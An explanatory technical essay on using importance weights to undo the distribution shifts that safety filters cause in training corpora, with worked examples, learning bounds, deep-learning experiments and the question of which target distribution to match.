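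| Documents | Before | Kept | Weight by subject | Weighted total | Weight by subject and detail | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 900 | 900 | 1 | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Biology | 60 | 54 | 1.11 | 60 | 1.11 | 60 |
| Virology for general readers | 10 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 2 | 10 |
| Technical virology | 20 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful | 10 | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| Effective sample size | | | | 878 | | 707 |

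Weighting by subject restores the total amount of virology, but most of it is now popular writing, of which there is two and a half times as much as in the original corpus. The finer weights restore the totals for both technical and popular virology, but the one remaining technical document has to count as 20, and the effective sample size falls to 707. If the filter had removed that document too, no weights could have restored technical virology.

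A real corpus is millions of times larger, so a developer would have far more than one technical document to weight. Having more documents makes the estimates less noisy, but the documents that pass the filter are no more typical. For example, if the filter keeps only papers without protocols, even a million of them will contain no protocols.

### The price of large weights

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, worked out how much large weights can cost a learning algorithm. The cost depends mainly on a measure of how far apart the two distributions are:

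$$d_2(p\|q)=\sum_x\frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)},\qquad \operatorname{Var}_q(w)=d_2(p\|q)-1$$

This is closely related to Kish's formula. If the weights average one, the effective sample size is roughly the number of items divided by $d_2$.

For a model chosen in advance, with a loss between 0 and 1, they show that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R\;\le\;\hat R_w+\frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2(p\|q)\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

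Here $R$ is the model's true average loss on the target distribution, $\hat R_w$ is its weighted average loss on the sample, $M$ is the largest weight and $n$ is the number of items. In the 1,000-document example, the target is the 990 harmless documents. With the weights rescaled to average one, $M$ is about 4.8 and $d_2$ is 1.09. At 95% confidence, the true loss exceeds the measured loss by at most 0.093. The corresponding bound for 960 equally weighted documents is 0.081, so weighting loosens the bound only slightly.

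The same formula gives a margin of 1.33 for the six virology documents alone, which is larger than the whole range of the loss and so guarantees nothing. Even with more documents, the guarantee would assume that they were drawn at random from virology, but the documents left after filtering are not a random sample.

Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Under mild conditions, the error of the weighted estimate can be at least $\sqrt{(d_2-1)/4n}$ with some fixed probability, so the variance is not just an artefact of a loose upper bound.

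In one experiment, a classifier was trained on points clustered more tightly than the points it was tested on. Weighting worked well when the spread of the training points was 0.75 times that of the test points. When it was 0.3 times, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points, because the few points far from the centre got enormous weights and determined the result. A safety filter can narrow a subject in a similar way by removing its most technical documents, and the few it misses would then get the largest weights.

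The usual remedy is trimming, in which a statistician sets a maximum weight and spreads the excess over the other items. Survey software often limits how much calibration can change a weight, and Haziza and Beaumont give typical limits of a factor of 2, 3 or 4 in either direction. In the example, a maximum of 3 makes the estimates more stable by raising the effective sample size from 878 to about 938. It also lowers the weighted virology total from 30 to 18, which loses two fifths of the share that weighting was meant to restore.

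Whether capping weights is worthwhile depends on why they are large. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that a well-chosen cap can speed up learning. In Cortes and colleagues' experiment, however, capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it only made the results worse. They expect capping to help less when large weights are correct than when they come from estimation errors. For a filter, this suggests capping a weight based on a classifier's guess about a few unusual images, but not one based on an exact count of a group.

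Coarser weights worked better than capped ones. Cortes and colleagues sorted the weights by size, divided them into bands and gave every item its band's average. The algorithm learned faster with these averages than with the exact weights. For surveys, Haziza and Beaumont similarly recommend grouping people by their predicted chance of responding and using each group's response rate. Both methods introduce some bias but reduce noise.

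A developer also has to use one set of weights for everything a model learns. In a simulation by Haziza and Beaumont, weighting removed the bias from estimates of nine traits but always made them noisier. For a trait whose correlation with the chance of selection was 0.5, the variance was nearly five times as high as without weights. Weighting reduced the total error from bias and noise only for traits with a correlation of about 0.5 or more. Most of what a language model learns has little to do with what a safety filter removes, so for most of it the weights only add noise. With moderate weights and a large corpus, that noise should be small.

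Some survey statisticians advise against weighting on traits that predict who responds but are unrelated to what the survey measures, because this produces extreme weights without reducing bias. Training a classifier only to tell filtered from unfiltered data does not exclude such traits. If a filter happened to remove many pages from old discussion forums, the classifier might give more weight to anything with a forum's layout, whatever its subject.

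### Combinations that raking leaves unrepaired

Weights can restore the frequency of each trait in a dataset while leaving combinations of traits too rare or too common. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 captioned pictures of people, 4,000 of women and 6,000 of men, and 100 of the captions contain "ceo". A filter removes 14% of the pictures of women and 6% of the pictures of men, but it removes half of the pictures of women whose captions contain "ceo".

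| Pictures captioned "ceo" | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| After filtering | 15 | 66 | 19% |
| After raking on "woman", "man" and "ceo" | 20 | 80 | 20% |

Raking, the survey method that adjusts weights until several totals are right at once, corrects the total for each of the three words exactly but raises women's share of the chief executives by only about one percentage point. A raking weight is the product of a factor for the person's gender and a factor for whether the caption says "ceo". The pictures of female chief executives need a weight of 2, but their two factors multiply to only 1.33 because neither word on its own lost close to half of its pictures.

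The weights that OpenAI computed have the same form, with CLIP's numbers in place of the words. They can correct a combination only if one of those numbers, or some mix of them, responds to the combination itself. CLIP may well have such a number or mix for women in business dress, but OpenAI's check can't show whether it does, because it counted "woman" and "man" only separately.

Pollsters use raking because they often know how many women and how many managers a country has, but not how many women are managers. A developer with the full dataset can count the combination directly and give those 15 pictures a weight of 2. This works for a few pairs of traits. With 20 yes-or-no traits, there are more than a million combinations, many of them empty after filtering, so someone still has to decide which combinations matter.

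### Keeping a random share of borderline items

Survey designers prevent undercoverage before they collect any data, by giving every unit a known chance of selection. A developer could similarly design a filter that gives every document a known chance of being kept. This remedy is an inference from survey practice. O'Brien's team, Anthropic and OpenAI don't describe using it in their accounts of filtering.

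The developer would set two thresholds instead of one, removing everything above the upper threshold and keeping everything below the lower one. The developer would randomly keep each item in between with a fixed probability $k$, and give each one kept the inverse probability weight, $1/k$. Technical and popular documents in this borderline range have the same chance of being kept, so the kept items are a fair sample of the range and the weights are exact.

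In the 1,000-document example, the filter removed 6 documents on biology, 24 on harmless virology and 10 harmful ones. Suppose 6 of the harmful documents are flagrant and the other 34 removed documents are borderline. Keeping one in four of the borderline documents would retain, on average, 1.5 on biology, 6 on virology and 1 harmful one, each with a weight of 4. Virology would then have 12 documents instead of 6, and nearly 5 of the new ones would be technical. The effective sample size would rise from 6 to 8.8 for virology and from 878 to about 901 for the whole corpus.

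*Importance Weighted Active Learning*, by Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, offers a precedent from machine learning. Its algorithm chooses which examples to pay people to label, then uses importance weights to correct the bias this creates. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) bounds the noise in importance-weighted estimates. If an item's chance of selection is $P$, its weighted term and that term's variance are both at most $1/P$. Keeping one item in four gives a bound of 4, and keeping one in a hundred raises it to 100.

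The drawback is that some harmful material remains. In the example, one harmful document with a weight of 4 affects the average loss as much as the four borderline harmful documents would have together. Lowering $k$ doesn't help, because the weight rises as fewer documents are kept. A weight below $1/k$ would reduce the harmful and harmless shares by the same proportion. Random selection does reduce the number of different harmful documents, which may matter if each contains different dangerous facts.

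Reweighting could undo the filtering if many of the borderline documents are harmful. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier that O'Brien and colleagues built for hazardous biology catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. For every 100 hazardous documents in a corpus, it would miss 2 and flag the other 98, along with about 125 harmless ones. If a developer treated everything flagged as borderline and kept one in ten, about 12 hazardous documents would remain instead of 2. Giving the flagged ones a weight of 10 would make those 12 count as 100, so the filter would no longer reduce the hazardous share of the training data. The method therefore makes sense only for a narrow borderline range where harmful documents are rare.

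Even a few retained documents may undo much of a filter's effect. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the material to filter out. The models' loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories stayed in the data. Shilov and colleagues also cite evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, which would mean that larger models need more accurate filters. That evidence concerns text written to manipulate a model, so it may not apply to ordinary virology papers.

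Checking only the random sample by hand would reduce the work. Surveys do something similar in two-phase sampling, asking many people a cheap first question to find the few who should get a detailed interview. In the case above, checkers would read about 22 documents instead of 223, discard the dangerous ones and leave the harmless ones with their weight of 10. The weights would then restore the harmless material without deliberately restoring the target, but they would also magnify the checkers' mistakes. If the checkers missed 5% of the dangerous documents, the missed ones would count as about five on average, compared with the two that the original classifier let through.

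Shilov and colleagues instead keep all uncertain documents at their ordinary weight and reserve a small part of the network for the target. Documents that clearly belong to the target can change only that part, uncertain ones can change the whole network, and the developer deletes the reserved part after training. In the bilingual test, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled. The model kept only about as much Spanish from it as an ordinary model would learn from one million tokens. Apparently, most of what it learned from the unlabelled text also ended up in the reserved part.

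In the Wikipedia experiment, the resulting model had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model, but more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than the more strictly filtered one. The method slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%, and the largest model tested had 254 million parameters. A developer who wants to keep borderline documents may prefer this method to weighting, because it is meant to separate harmful knowledge from harmless knowledge, whereas weighting restores both together.

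## Whether weights change what a large network learns

Weighting changes the loss that training minimises, but it doesn't always change what a large neural network learns. A network with enough parameters can bring the loss on every training example close to zero, so it doesn't have to accept more error on some examples to reduce it on others, however unequal their weights.

### Cats and dogs after 1,000 passes

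Byrd and Lipton found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019) that importance weights lose their effect on deep classifiers as training continues. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained nine networks at each ratio for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. They counted how many test images each network labelled as dogs.

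Early in training, networks trained with more weight on dogs labelled more images as dogs. The differences then shrank, and by the end most of the weight ratios gave the same results as no weighting. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Networks with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The 82% is slightly inflated because it compares majority votes of nine networks, which cancel out some of the randomness. Still, changing the weighting seems to have affected the labels no more than changing the random starting point.

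Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The weights again lost their effect, but with the more extreme ratios this took over 100 epochs. Developers usually fine-tune BERT on such a task for three or four epochs, and at that point the weights would still have made a difference.

One of their experiments closely resembles the repair of a filtered dataset. They removed some of the cats or some of the dogs, then reduced the weight of the other class by the same factor. Removing the images made the networks favour the larger class, and the weights didn't restore the balance. This suggests that weights may not reverse a filter's effects either.

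*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the test with ratios of up to 128:1, and the differences disappeared by about epoch 230. Vo also tried to test covariate shift by training networks to separate animals from vehicles after changing the proportions of cats to dogs and cars to trucks. That test was inconclusive because every network, including those trained without any shift, scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

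### Why the effect fades

A classifier gives each example a score, and the margin $m$ measures how far that score lies on the correct side. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an example with a large margin has a loss of about $e^{-m}$. Multiplying this by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 5.5 from the margin. That is a large change when margins are around 2. But once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores, and the margins grow without limit. At a margin of 500, subtracting 5.5 makes almost no difference.

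Because $e^{-m}$ falls so quickly as the margin $m$ grows, the examples with the smallest margins soon account for nearly all the remaining loss. For linear classifiers, Daniel Soudry and colleagues had already proved that training approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) uses whole-number weights to explain why reweighting doesn't change this boundary. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and the two extra copies don't move the boundary because it depends only on where the examples lie.

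Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out how fast this happens for a linear classifier that can separate its data. After $t$ training steps, the distance between its direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\ln n+D_{KL}(p^*\|w)+M}{\gamma^*\ln t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $M$ limits the size of the weights and $\gamma^*$ is the largest possible margin. The divergence compares the weights with $p^*$, which describes how much each example contributes to the maximum-margin solution. The weights appear only in the numerator, so their influence vanishes as $t$ grows. But $\ln t$ grows so slowly that halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The theorem therefore allows the weights to still matter at the end of any realistic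 training run.

Xu and colleagues also studied data that a linear classifier can't separate. The classifier has to make some errors on such data, and the weights permanently affect which ones.

Adjusting the example weights during training, for instance by raising them wherever the loss is high, doesn't help sufficiently wide networks that fit their training data exactly. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training). Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared-error loss. Each training step moves the parameters by some combination of the training inputs, and only one such combination fits every example, so the weights change only the path to that solution. When Zhai and colleagues trained a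 linear model on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, they got the same parameters with no weights, fixed weights and adaptive weights.

### Ways of preserving the effect

If the trouble comes from scores that grow without limit, a penalty on large parameters should help. L2 regularisation adds such a penalty to the loss, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't penalise large parameters and didn't restore any of the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also preserved some of the effect in one type of network, though they couldn't explain why.

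L2 regularisation is an awkward remedy because the effect of the weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has no connection with the proportions the developer is trying to restore. According to Zhai and colleagues, the penalty also doesn't help unless it is large enough to worsen the fit to the training data. In Vo's experiments, L2 regularisation helped when the classes were equal in size but not when one was much smaller, which is the relevant case after filtering.

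A developer can instead stop training early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the others. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had made similar progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both kinds of training eventually reach the same result, so the weights only help the rare digits catch up sooner.

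Wang and colleagues attribute the fading effect of weights to the exponential tail of the loss. They replace it with a tail that falls more slowly, such as $1/m$, where $m$ is the margin. A weight of 4 then turns the loss into $4/m$, which is the loss of an unweighted example with a quarter of the margin. Because this effect is proportional to the margin, it doesn't become negligible as margins grow. In tests on two image datasets, networks trained with the new loss and weights were as much as 9% more accurate than those trained with weighted cross-entropy. In the case they analyse mathematically, the best weight was roughly the cube of the standard one.

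Standard weights can also be too small for models that can't fit their data exactly. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the retraining of a network's last layer, where the number of examples is often larger than the number of parameters but not by much. Let $\pi$ be the rarer class's share of the data and $\delta$ the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. Under simplified assumptions, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

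$$\rho=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

If the rarer class makes up 20% of the data, the standard weight is 4, but the formula gives 7 when there are five examples per parameter. With fewer than two and a half examples per parameter, no weight equalises the errors. With a very large number of examples per parameter, the formula's second term disappears and the standard weight is correct.

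### From classifying to generating

All these studies concern classifiers, which can be right about every training example at once. Weighting works very differently in a generative model, because the model has a fixed amount of probability to divide among all possible outputs, and giving more to one means giving less to others.

Let $m(x)$ now stand for the probability that a model gives to item $x$. Training with weights on filtered data minimises

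$$L(m)=-\sum_x q(x)\,w(x)\ln m(x)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_x m(x)=1$$

At the minimum, a small amount of probability must be worth the same wherever the model puts it. The ratio $q(x)w(x)/m(x)$ is then the same for every $x$, and since the probabilities add up to one,

$$m^*(x)=\frac{w(x)\,q(x)}{\sum_{x'}w(x')\,q(x')}$$

The best model, $m^*$, is the filtered distribution multiplied by the weights and rescaled. A more powerful network gets closer to $m^*$, so the weights still matter when the network is large.

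In the earlier example of images captioned "a ceo", weights of 700/665 for men and 300/210 for women make the optimum 70% men, as in the original data, instead of 76%. (Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, learn to remove noise by minimising squared error instead of log loss. The result is similar, because the best guess about the noise becomes an average over the weighted data.)

Weights also matter when a network is too small to represent the whole distribution, as they did for Shimodaira's simple models. Gogolashvili and colleagues extend his result to a flexible form of regression, in which the model approaches the best approximation under the weighted distribution.

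The derivation assumes that many outputs compete for the same probability, but a network trained on finite data may be able to avoid this competition. Suppose each picture of a chief executive had its own caption, such as "ceo of a Leeds bakery, 2011". A network that memorised which picture belonged to which caption would fit every example perfectly, and the weights would have no more effect than they did on cats and dogs. Uncertainty about the right answer is not enough to make the weights matter either. When Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of their training images the wrong label, the networks could still fit every label, and the weights made no meaningful difference.

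Text is harder to memorise in this way because short contexts recur with different continuations. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which might precede "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother". The paper proves that in a linear model with fixed representations of each context, under certain conditions, the difference between two tokens' scores converges to the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. Weighting replaces those frequencies with weighted ones. If every passage that continues with "doctor" had a weight of 2, the score for "doctor" would rise by $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) relative to the others, and more training wouldn't remove the difference.

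However, a context of several hundred words usually occurs only once, so a network that made enough passes over a corpus could still memorise what comes next. Byrd and Lipton's image networks made 1,000 passes, while the language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without biothreat text made slightly more than one. On a first pass, a model has to predict each passage before training on it, so it can't have memorised the passage unless there are copies elsewhere. Weights should therefore keep most of their effect in ordinary language-model pretraining.

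For images, the evidence fits the derivation reasonably well. Choi and colleagues trained face generators with weights, and these were about half as skewed as unweighted ones. OpenAI also changed the output of DALL·E 2's predecessor by training it further with weights. Neither result shows what would happen with much longer training.

### When weights become repetition

Giving a document a weight of 20 changes the average loss as much as including 20 copies of it, but the weight multiplies that document's gradient by 20 in a single step. If documents otherwise produce gradients of similar size, unequal weights raise the variance of the gradient by the same factor by which they reduce the effective sample size. For example, if one document in a thousand has a weight of 20 and the rest have a weight of 1, the variance is about 35% higher, and a developer would need to average over about 35%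 more documents at each step to compensate.

Showing the document 20 times at different points in training avoids the oversized steps, but the network may memorise the text. As it gets better at predicting the document, each further copy changes the network less. Very large weights can therefore be self-defeating, because they recreate the conditions in which classifiers stopped responding to weights, though only for a few documents.

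*Olmix* (2026), which presents a method for choosing the mixture of sources in a language model's training data, criticises earlier methods for assuming that text never runs out and recommends limiting how often it is repeated. If code makes up 5% of the available text and a developer wants it to make up 40% of training, the model may have to train on the code eight times. With a limit of four repeats, the chosen mixture performed about as well as before. When the researchers relaxed the limit, the shares of the most useful sources, such as software development, kept rising. An explicit limit is therefore necessary, because the method would evidently repeat those sources more often without one.

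The limit of four was a setting to test, so it doesn't establish where repetition stops being useful. Reflection stayed well below that limit when it repeated the code in Beam's corpus, but a weight of 20 on the only technical virology document to survive a filter would far exceed it.

### Reweighting the sources of a language model

The best evidence that weights affect large language models comes from studies that change the proportions of data sources. None of these studies tested whether weights can repair the effects of safety filtering.

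*Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) uses importance weights to choose which documents a model trains on. Its method, DSIR, sorts the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each document into 10,000 groups and counts how many fall in each. It then estimates how much more probable those counts are in a target collection than in the raw data, and uses this ratio to set the document's chance of selection. DSIR took 4.5 hours to select 100 million documents from The Pile.

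BERT-style models trained from scratch on text selected to resemble Wikipedia and books averaged 82.3% on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 80.3% for models trained on a random selection. But in a separate experiment on eight specialised tasks, selecting data to match the least suitable of the eight targets lowered scores by 6% on average, and by 30% on a test of recognising partisan news.

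How the weights were estimated also mattered. In the experiment on specialised tasks, DSIR's weights, which are based on word counts, gave an average score of 83.8, compared with 82.6 for random selection. Weights from a classifier trained to tell target text from raw text, which is closer to OpenAI's method for DALL·E 2, gave 83.2. Xie and colleagues suggest that classifier weights need more careful tuning.

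DSIR never selects the same document twice, so it avoids the problems of repetition by discarding other text. This works when the raw data is plentiful. The GLUE experiment used about 3% of The Pile, so a kind of text could become about 30 times as common without any repeats. Developers normally want to keep nearly everything that remains after a safety filter. Making the surviving virology text five times as common without repeats would require discarding about four fifths of the other documents.

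A method called DoReMi tests source weights on a much larger model. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, first trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on the default mixture of The Pile's 22 sources. They then trained a second model of the same size and, at each step, measured how much worse it was than the reference on each source. If $\lambda_i$ is this shortfall for source $i$, the source's weight $\alpha_i$ changes by the rule

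$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\frac{\alpha_i\,e^{\lambda_i}}{\sum_j\alpha_j\,e^{\lambda_j}}$$

with a small adjustment that keeps any weight from reaching zero. Sources on which the model still has something to learn gain weight. Finally, they averaged the weights over the whole run and used them as the mixture for a model with 8 billion parameters. Some of the shares changed enormously:

| Source in The Pile | Default share (%) | DoReMi share (%) |
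|---|---|---|
| General web pages (Pile-CC) | 11.2 | 60.6 |
| Philosophy papers | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| Books (Books3) | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 10.7 | 0.5 |

The new mixture raised the average score on five tests by 6.5 percentage points, and the model trained on it reached the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Both models were the same size and trained on the same number of tokens, so this is strong evidence that the proportions of the training data still matter for a model with billions of parameters.

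Zhai and colleagues include the technique DoReMi uses to adjust its weights among those that eventually stop making a difference. But their theorem applies only to a network that fits its training data exactly, and DoReMi's 8-billion-parameter models were trained on up to about 105 billion tokens, presumably far too many to memorise, so the two results don't conflict.

The new mixture improved predictions on all 22 sources, even the biomedical papers, whose share had fallen by a factor of 23. Xie and colleagues suggest that some sources need few examples because they are either very easy or close to random, and that what the model learns from other sources helps it predict these. A subject's share of the corpus is therefore a poor guide to how well a model learns it.

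DoReMi was less successful on another dataset, GLaM, which has only eight sources. Its first set of weights did no better than equal weights, but a second round, starting from the first, produced weights that did as well as those earlier researchers had tuned on the test tasks. DoReMi's weights also depend on the choice of small model. Using one with a billion parameters instead of 280 million shifted weight to a different collection of web pages.

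Weights on smaller units of text have had worse results, as in Korbak and colleagues' attempt to reduce toxicity by weighting sentences.

The successes also had an advantage that a developer wouldn't have after filtering. When DoReMi gives more weight to philosophy papers, the model trains on more of the full range of philosophy papers in The Pile, but extra weight on virology would apply only to the papers the filter had kept.

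## Which distribution the filtered data should match

A developer who repairs a filtered dataset has to decide which distribution it should match. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI chose to match the unfiltered dataset. Another option is the unfiltered dataset without the items that really were harmful. A developer could also choose a different target, such as equal numbers of women and men. Experiments can show how each choice affects a model, but the right choice also depends on what people want models to learn.

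### A filter that makes no mistakes

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images of people, half of women and half of men. Ten percent of the images of women are sexual, compared with 2% of the images of men. A perfect filter removes 500 images of women and 100 of men. That leaves 4,500 images of women and 4,900 of men, so women's share falls from 50% to 47.9%.

The difference of 2.1 percentage points counts as a shift to repair if the filtered data should match the whole original dataset, but not if it should match only the harmless images in that dataset, because women make up 47.9% of those too.

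If the filter also removes 5% of the harmless images of women by mistake, another 225 disappear and women's share drops to 46.6%. Both developers now see damage, but they disagree about how much:

| Target | Women's share wanted | Shift with a perfect filter | Shift with the mistakes | Weight of a woman's image relative to a man's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.0% | 2.1 points | 3.4 points | 1.15 |
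| Harmless original | 47.9% | 0 | 1.3 points | 1.05 |

A developer who wanted equal numbers for their own sake would also get the results in the top row, but only because this dataset happened to start out equal.

The weights follow from the group's harmful fraction, $h_G$, and its false positive rate, $f_G$. If the filter catches everything harmful, a fraction $(1-h_G)(1-f_G)$ of the group survives. Up to a constant, the weights are

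$$w_{\text{original}}=\frac{1}{(1-h_G)(1-f_G)},\qquad w_{\text{harmless}}=\frac{1}{1-f_G}$$

Matching the original brings in the extra factor $1/(1-h_G)$, which compensates for images that the developer removed on purpose.

The distribution of the original data with only the harmful images removed is harder to measure, because people have to agree on which of the removed images are harmful. They may disagree. For example, the students who reviewed flagged sentences for Stranisci and colleagues wanted to keep an advertisement for call girls.

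Most of the images that OpenAI removed for DALL·E 2 broke no rule, so the two targets may have been fairly close. But if the wrongly removed images were split evenly between women and men, the sexual images could still account for most of the skew.

### Restoring balance and keeping harm out

Developers who filter don't want to match the original distribution exactly, because it includes the pornography they removed. OpenAI tried to restore only the frequency of broad categories of images. This can still work against the filter, because the categories with the largest share $h_G$ of harmful images are also the ones whose remaining images get the largest weight, $1/(1-h_G)$.

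Suppose a dataset of 100,000 images includes 1,000 of people in bedrooms wearing very little, which a weak classifier would treat as one category. Of these, 900 are pornographic and 100 are harmless. The filter removes 99% of the pornographic images and wrongly removes 20 of the harmless ones.

| Images in the category | Before filtering | After filtering | Weighted to match the original | Weighted to match the harmless original |
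|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic | 900 | 9 | 101 | 10 |
| Harmless | 100 | 80 | 899 | 90 |

To match the original dataset, each of the 89 remaining images needs a weight of about 11. The nine pornographic images that the filter missed then count as 101, so weighting restores about a ninth of what the developer wanted to remove. Harmless but suggestive images also count for nine times as much as they did in the original. Matching only the harmless part of the original dataset takes a weight of 1.12.

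Filters miss some explicit material. DataComp's builders filtered their captions for sexual content, yet Hong and colleagues estimate that 6.3 to 7.2 million of the 12.8 billion remaining captions were sexually explicit. They consider this an underestimate because they checked only English captions from websites already classed as unsafe.

Weighting such leftovers may make a model less safe. This is worth testing because weights change the proportion of unsafe training images, which matters more than their number. In *No Safe Dose*, researchers doubled the training time of a model whose data was 0.6% unsafe, and its rate of unsafe outputs barely changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the proportion of unsafe images added 1.6 points. To make 5% of the training data unsafe, the researchers repeated the same 96,000 unsafe images about 4.3 times on average, which is much like giving each a weight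 of 4.3, and the rate of unsafe outputs rose by about five points.

Images of nudity had a particularly large effect on unsafe outputs, about three times that of weapons per image. They made up 27.9% of the unsafe images in the unfiltered dataset and accounted for 1.8 points of the rise, while images of weapons made up 37.5% and accounted for 0.8 points. If a filter skews a dataset towards men because it removes sexual images of women, reweighting will give the largest weights to images that resemble nudity.

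In the bedroom example, weighting raises the pornographic share of the whole dataset from 0.009% to 0.1%. If unsafe output rises linearly at such low levels, the rates in *No Safe Dose* imply an increase of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points on prompts that mostly try to elicit unsafe images. A test with 10,000 prompts could easily miss that. But if the filter caught only 90% of the pornography, weighting would make the 90 missed images count as 529, and the increase would be about 1.5 to 2.4 points. That would be a substantial loss, since removing every flagged image in *No Safe Dose* lowered unsafe output by only about four points.

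These are rough guesses, because neither OpenAI nor *No Safe Dose* reports how often a reweighted model produces unsafe output. If the developer adds the weights by training a finished filtered model further, as OpenAI did, a test would need to compare that model with an unweighted copy given the same amount of further training. Otherwise, researchers could attribute an effect of the extra training to the weights. *No Safe Dose* found that further training on a small collection of entirely safe images raised the filtered model's unsafe outputs from 16.6% to 25.3%.

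A more cautious repair would weight images by gender alone. In the dataset of 10,000 people, a weight of 1.17 on every image of a woman and 1.02 on every image of a man restores women's 50% share. No image gets a large weight, so any pornography the filter missed stays rare. But women on beaches would remain too rare, as in the photograph archive.

### Why developers might still choose the original

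A developer can easily audit whether the filtered data matches the original, because they have both datasets and can count the same words or groups in each. They don't first have to decide which removed items were harmful or what a fair dataset would look like. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can show that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. This is a problem for anyone who wants training data to mirror the world, since nobody knows how often most things in it occur, but a developer can measure the original corpus directly.

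This target also gives the developer a limited and fairly clear responsibility to undo the changes its own filter caused. The question of how many chief executives in a model's pictures should be women, for example, is better settled separately from the filtering of sexual images.

The developer has to decide which features to match and which version of the data to treat as the original. Developers have trained image models on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. Its builders had already used CLIP to discard most of the raw data, and Hong's team found that this kind of filtering favoured Western websites in DataComp. If a developer applied a safety filter to LAION-400M and then restored the original proportions, the result would keep any preference the CLIP filter had introduced. Matching the raw web data instead would avoid this, but it would also restore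 proportions that the earlier filter changed for good reasons, such as the share of images with useless captions.

### An original that was already skewed

The strongest objection to restoring the original distribution is that doing so also restores its imbalances. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label nearly 200 million pictured people in that dataset. The software labelled 42% as men and 35% as women, and the rest were mostly unclear. Women made up about 45.5% of the people labelled as either men or women.

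If the imperfect filter from the earlier example were applied to people in these proportions, women's share would fall to 42.1%. That is 3.4 points below their share of the original data, 1.3 points below their share of the harmless part of the original data, and 7.9 points below an equal share. More than half of the 7.9-point gap existed before any safety filtering, so a developer who aims for equality would be correcting much more than the filter's effect.

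Models learn such imbalances. Girrbach and colleagues measured the share of women in images captioned with each of more than 2,000 words for social roles, then compared it with the share in images that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produced from the same word. A linear fit explained about 64% of the variation between words. The comparison is indirect because Stable Diffusion was trained on a larger dataset related to the one they measured. Still, it suggests that a developer who restores the original proportions will also restore many of the associations.

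OpenAI accepted this limit, leaving the original dataset's biases aside as a difficult problem, both socially and technically.

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes statistical bias from societal bias. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) explains that statistical bias is a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, while societal bias is a mismatch between the world as it is and the world as it should be. A web corpus can have both, since the web is not an accurate sample of the world. Undoing a filter's effects does not correct either kind of bias in the original corpus.

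*Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) argues that statistical bias is the easiest kind to define and measure, but that an algorithm can also reinforce injustice by reproducing it accurately. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter makes a similar argument about preserving existing inequalities in the Oxford Internet Institute's *New approach needed to address bias in machine learning and AI systems*, saying that "the status quo is not neutral". She and her colleagues classified 13 fairness measures as "bias preserving", and argue that using them for decisions about people in Europe requires legal justification. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* bases this argument on European non-discrimination law, which it interprets as aiming to reduce inequality over time.

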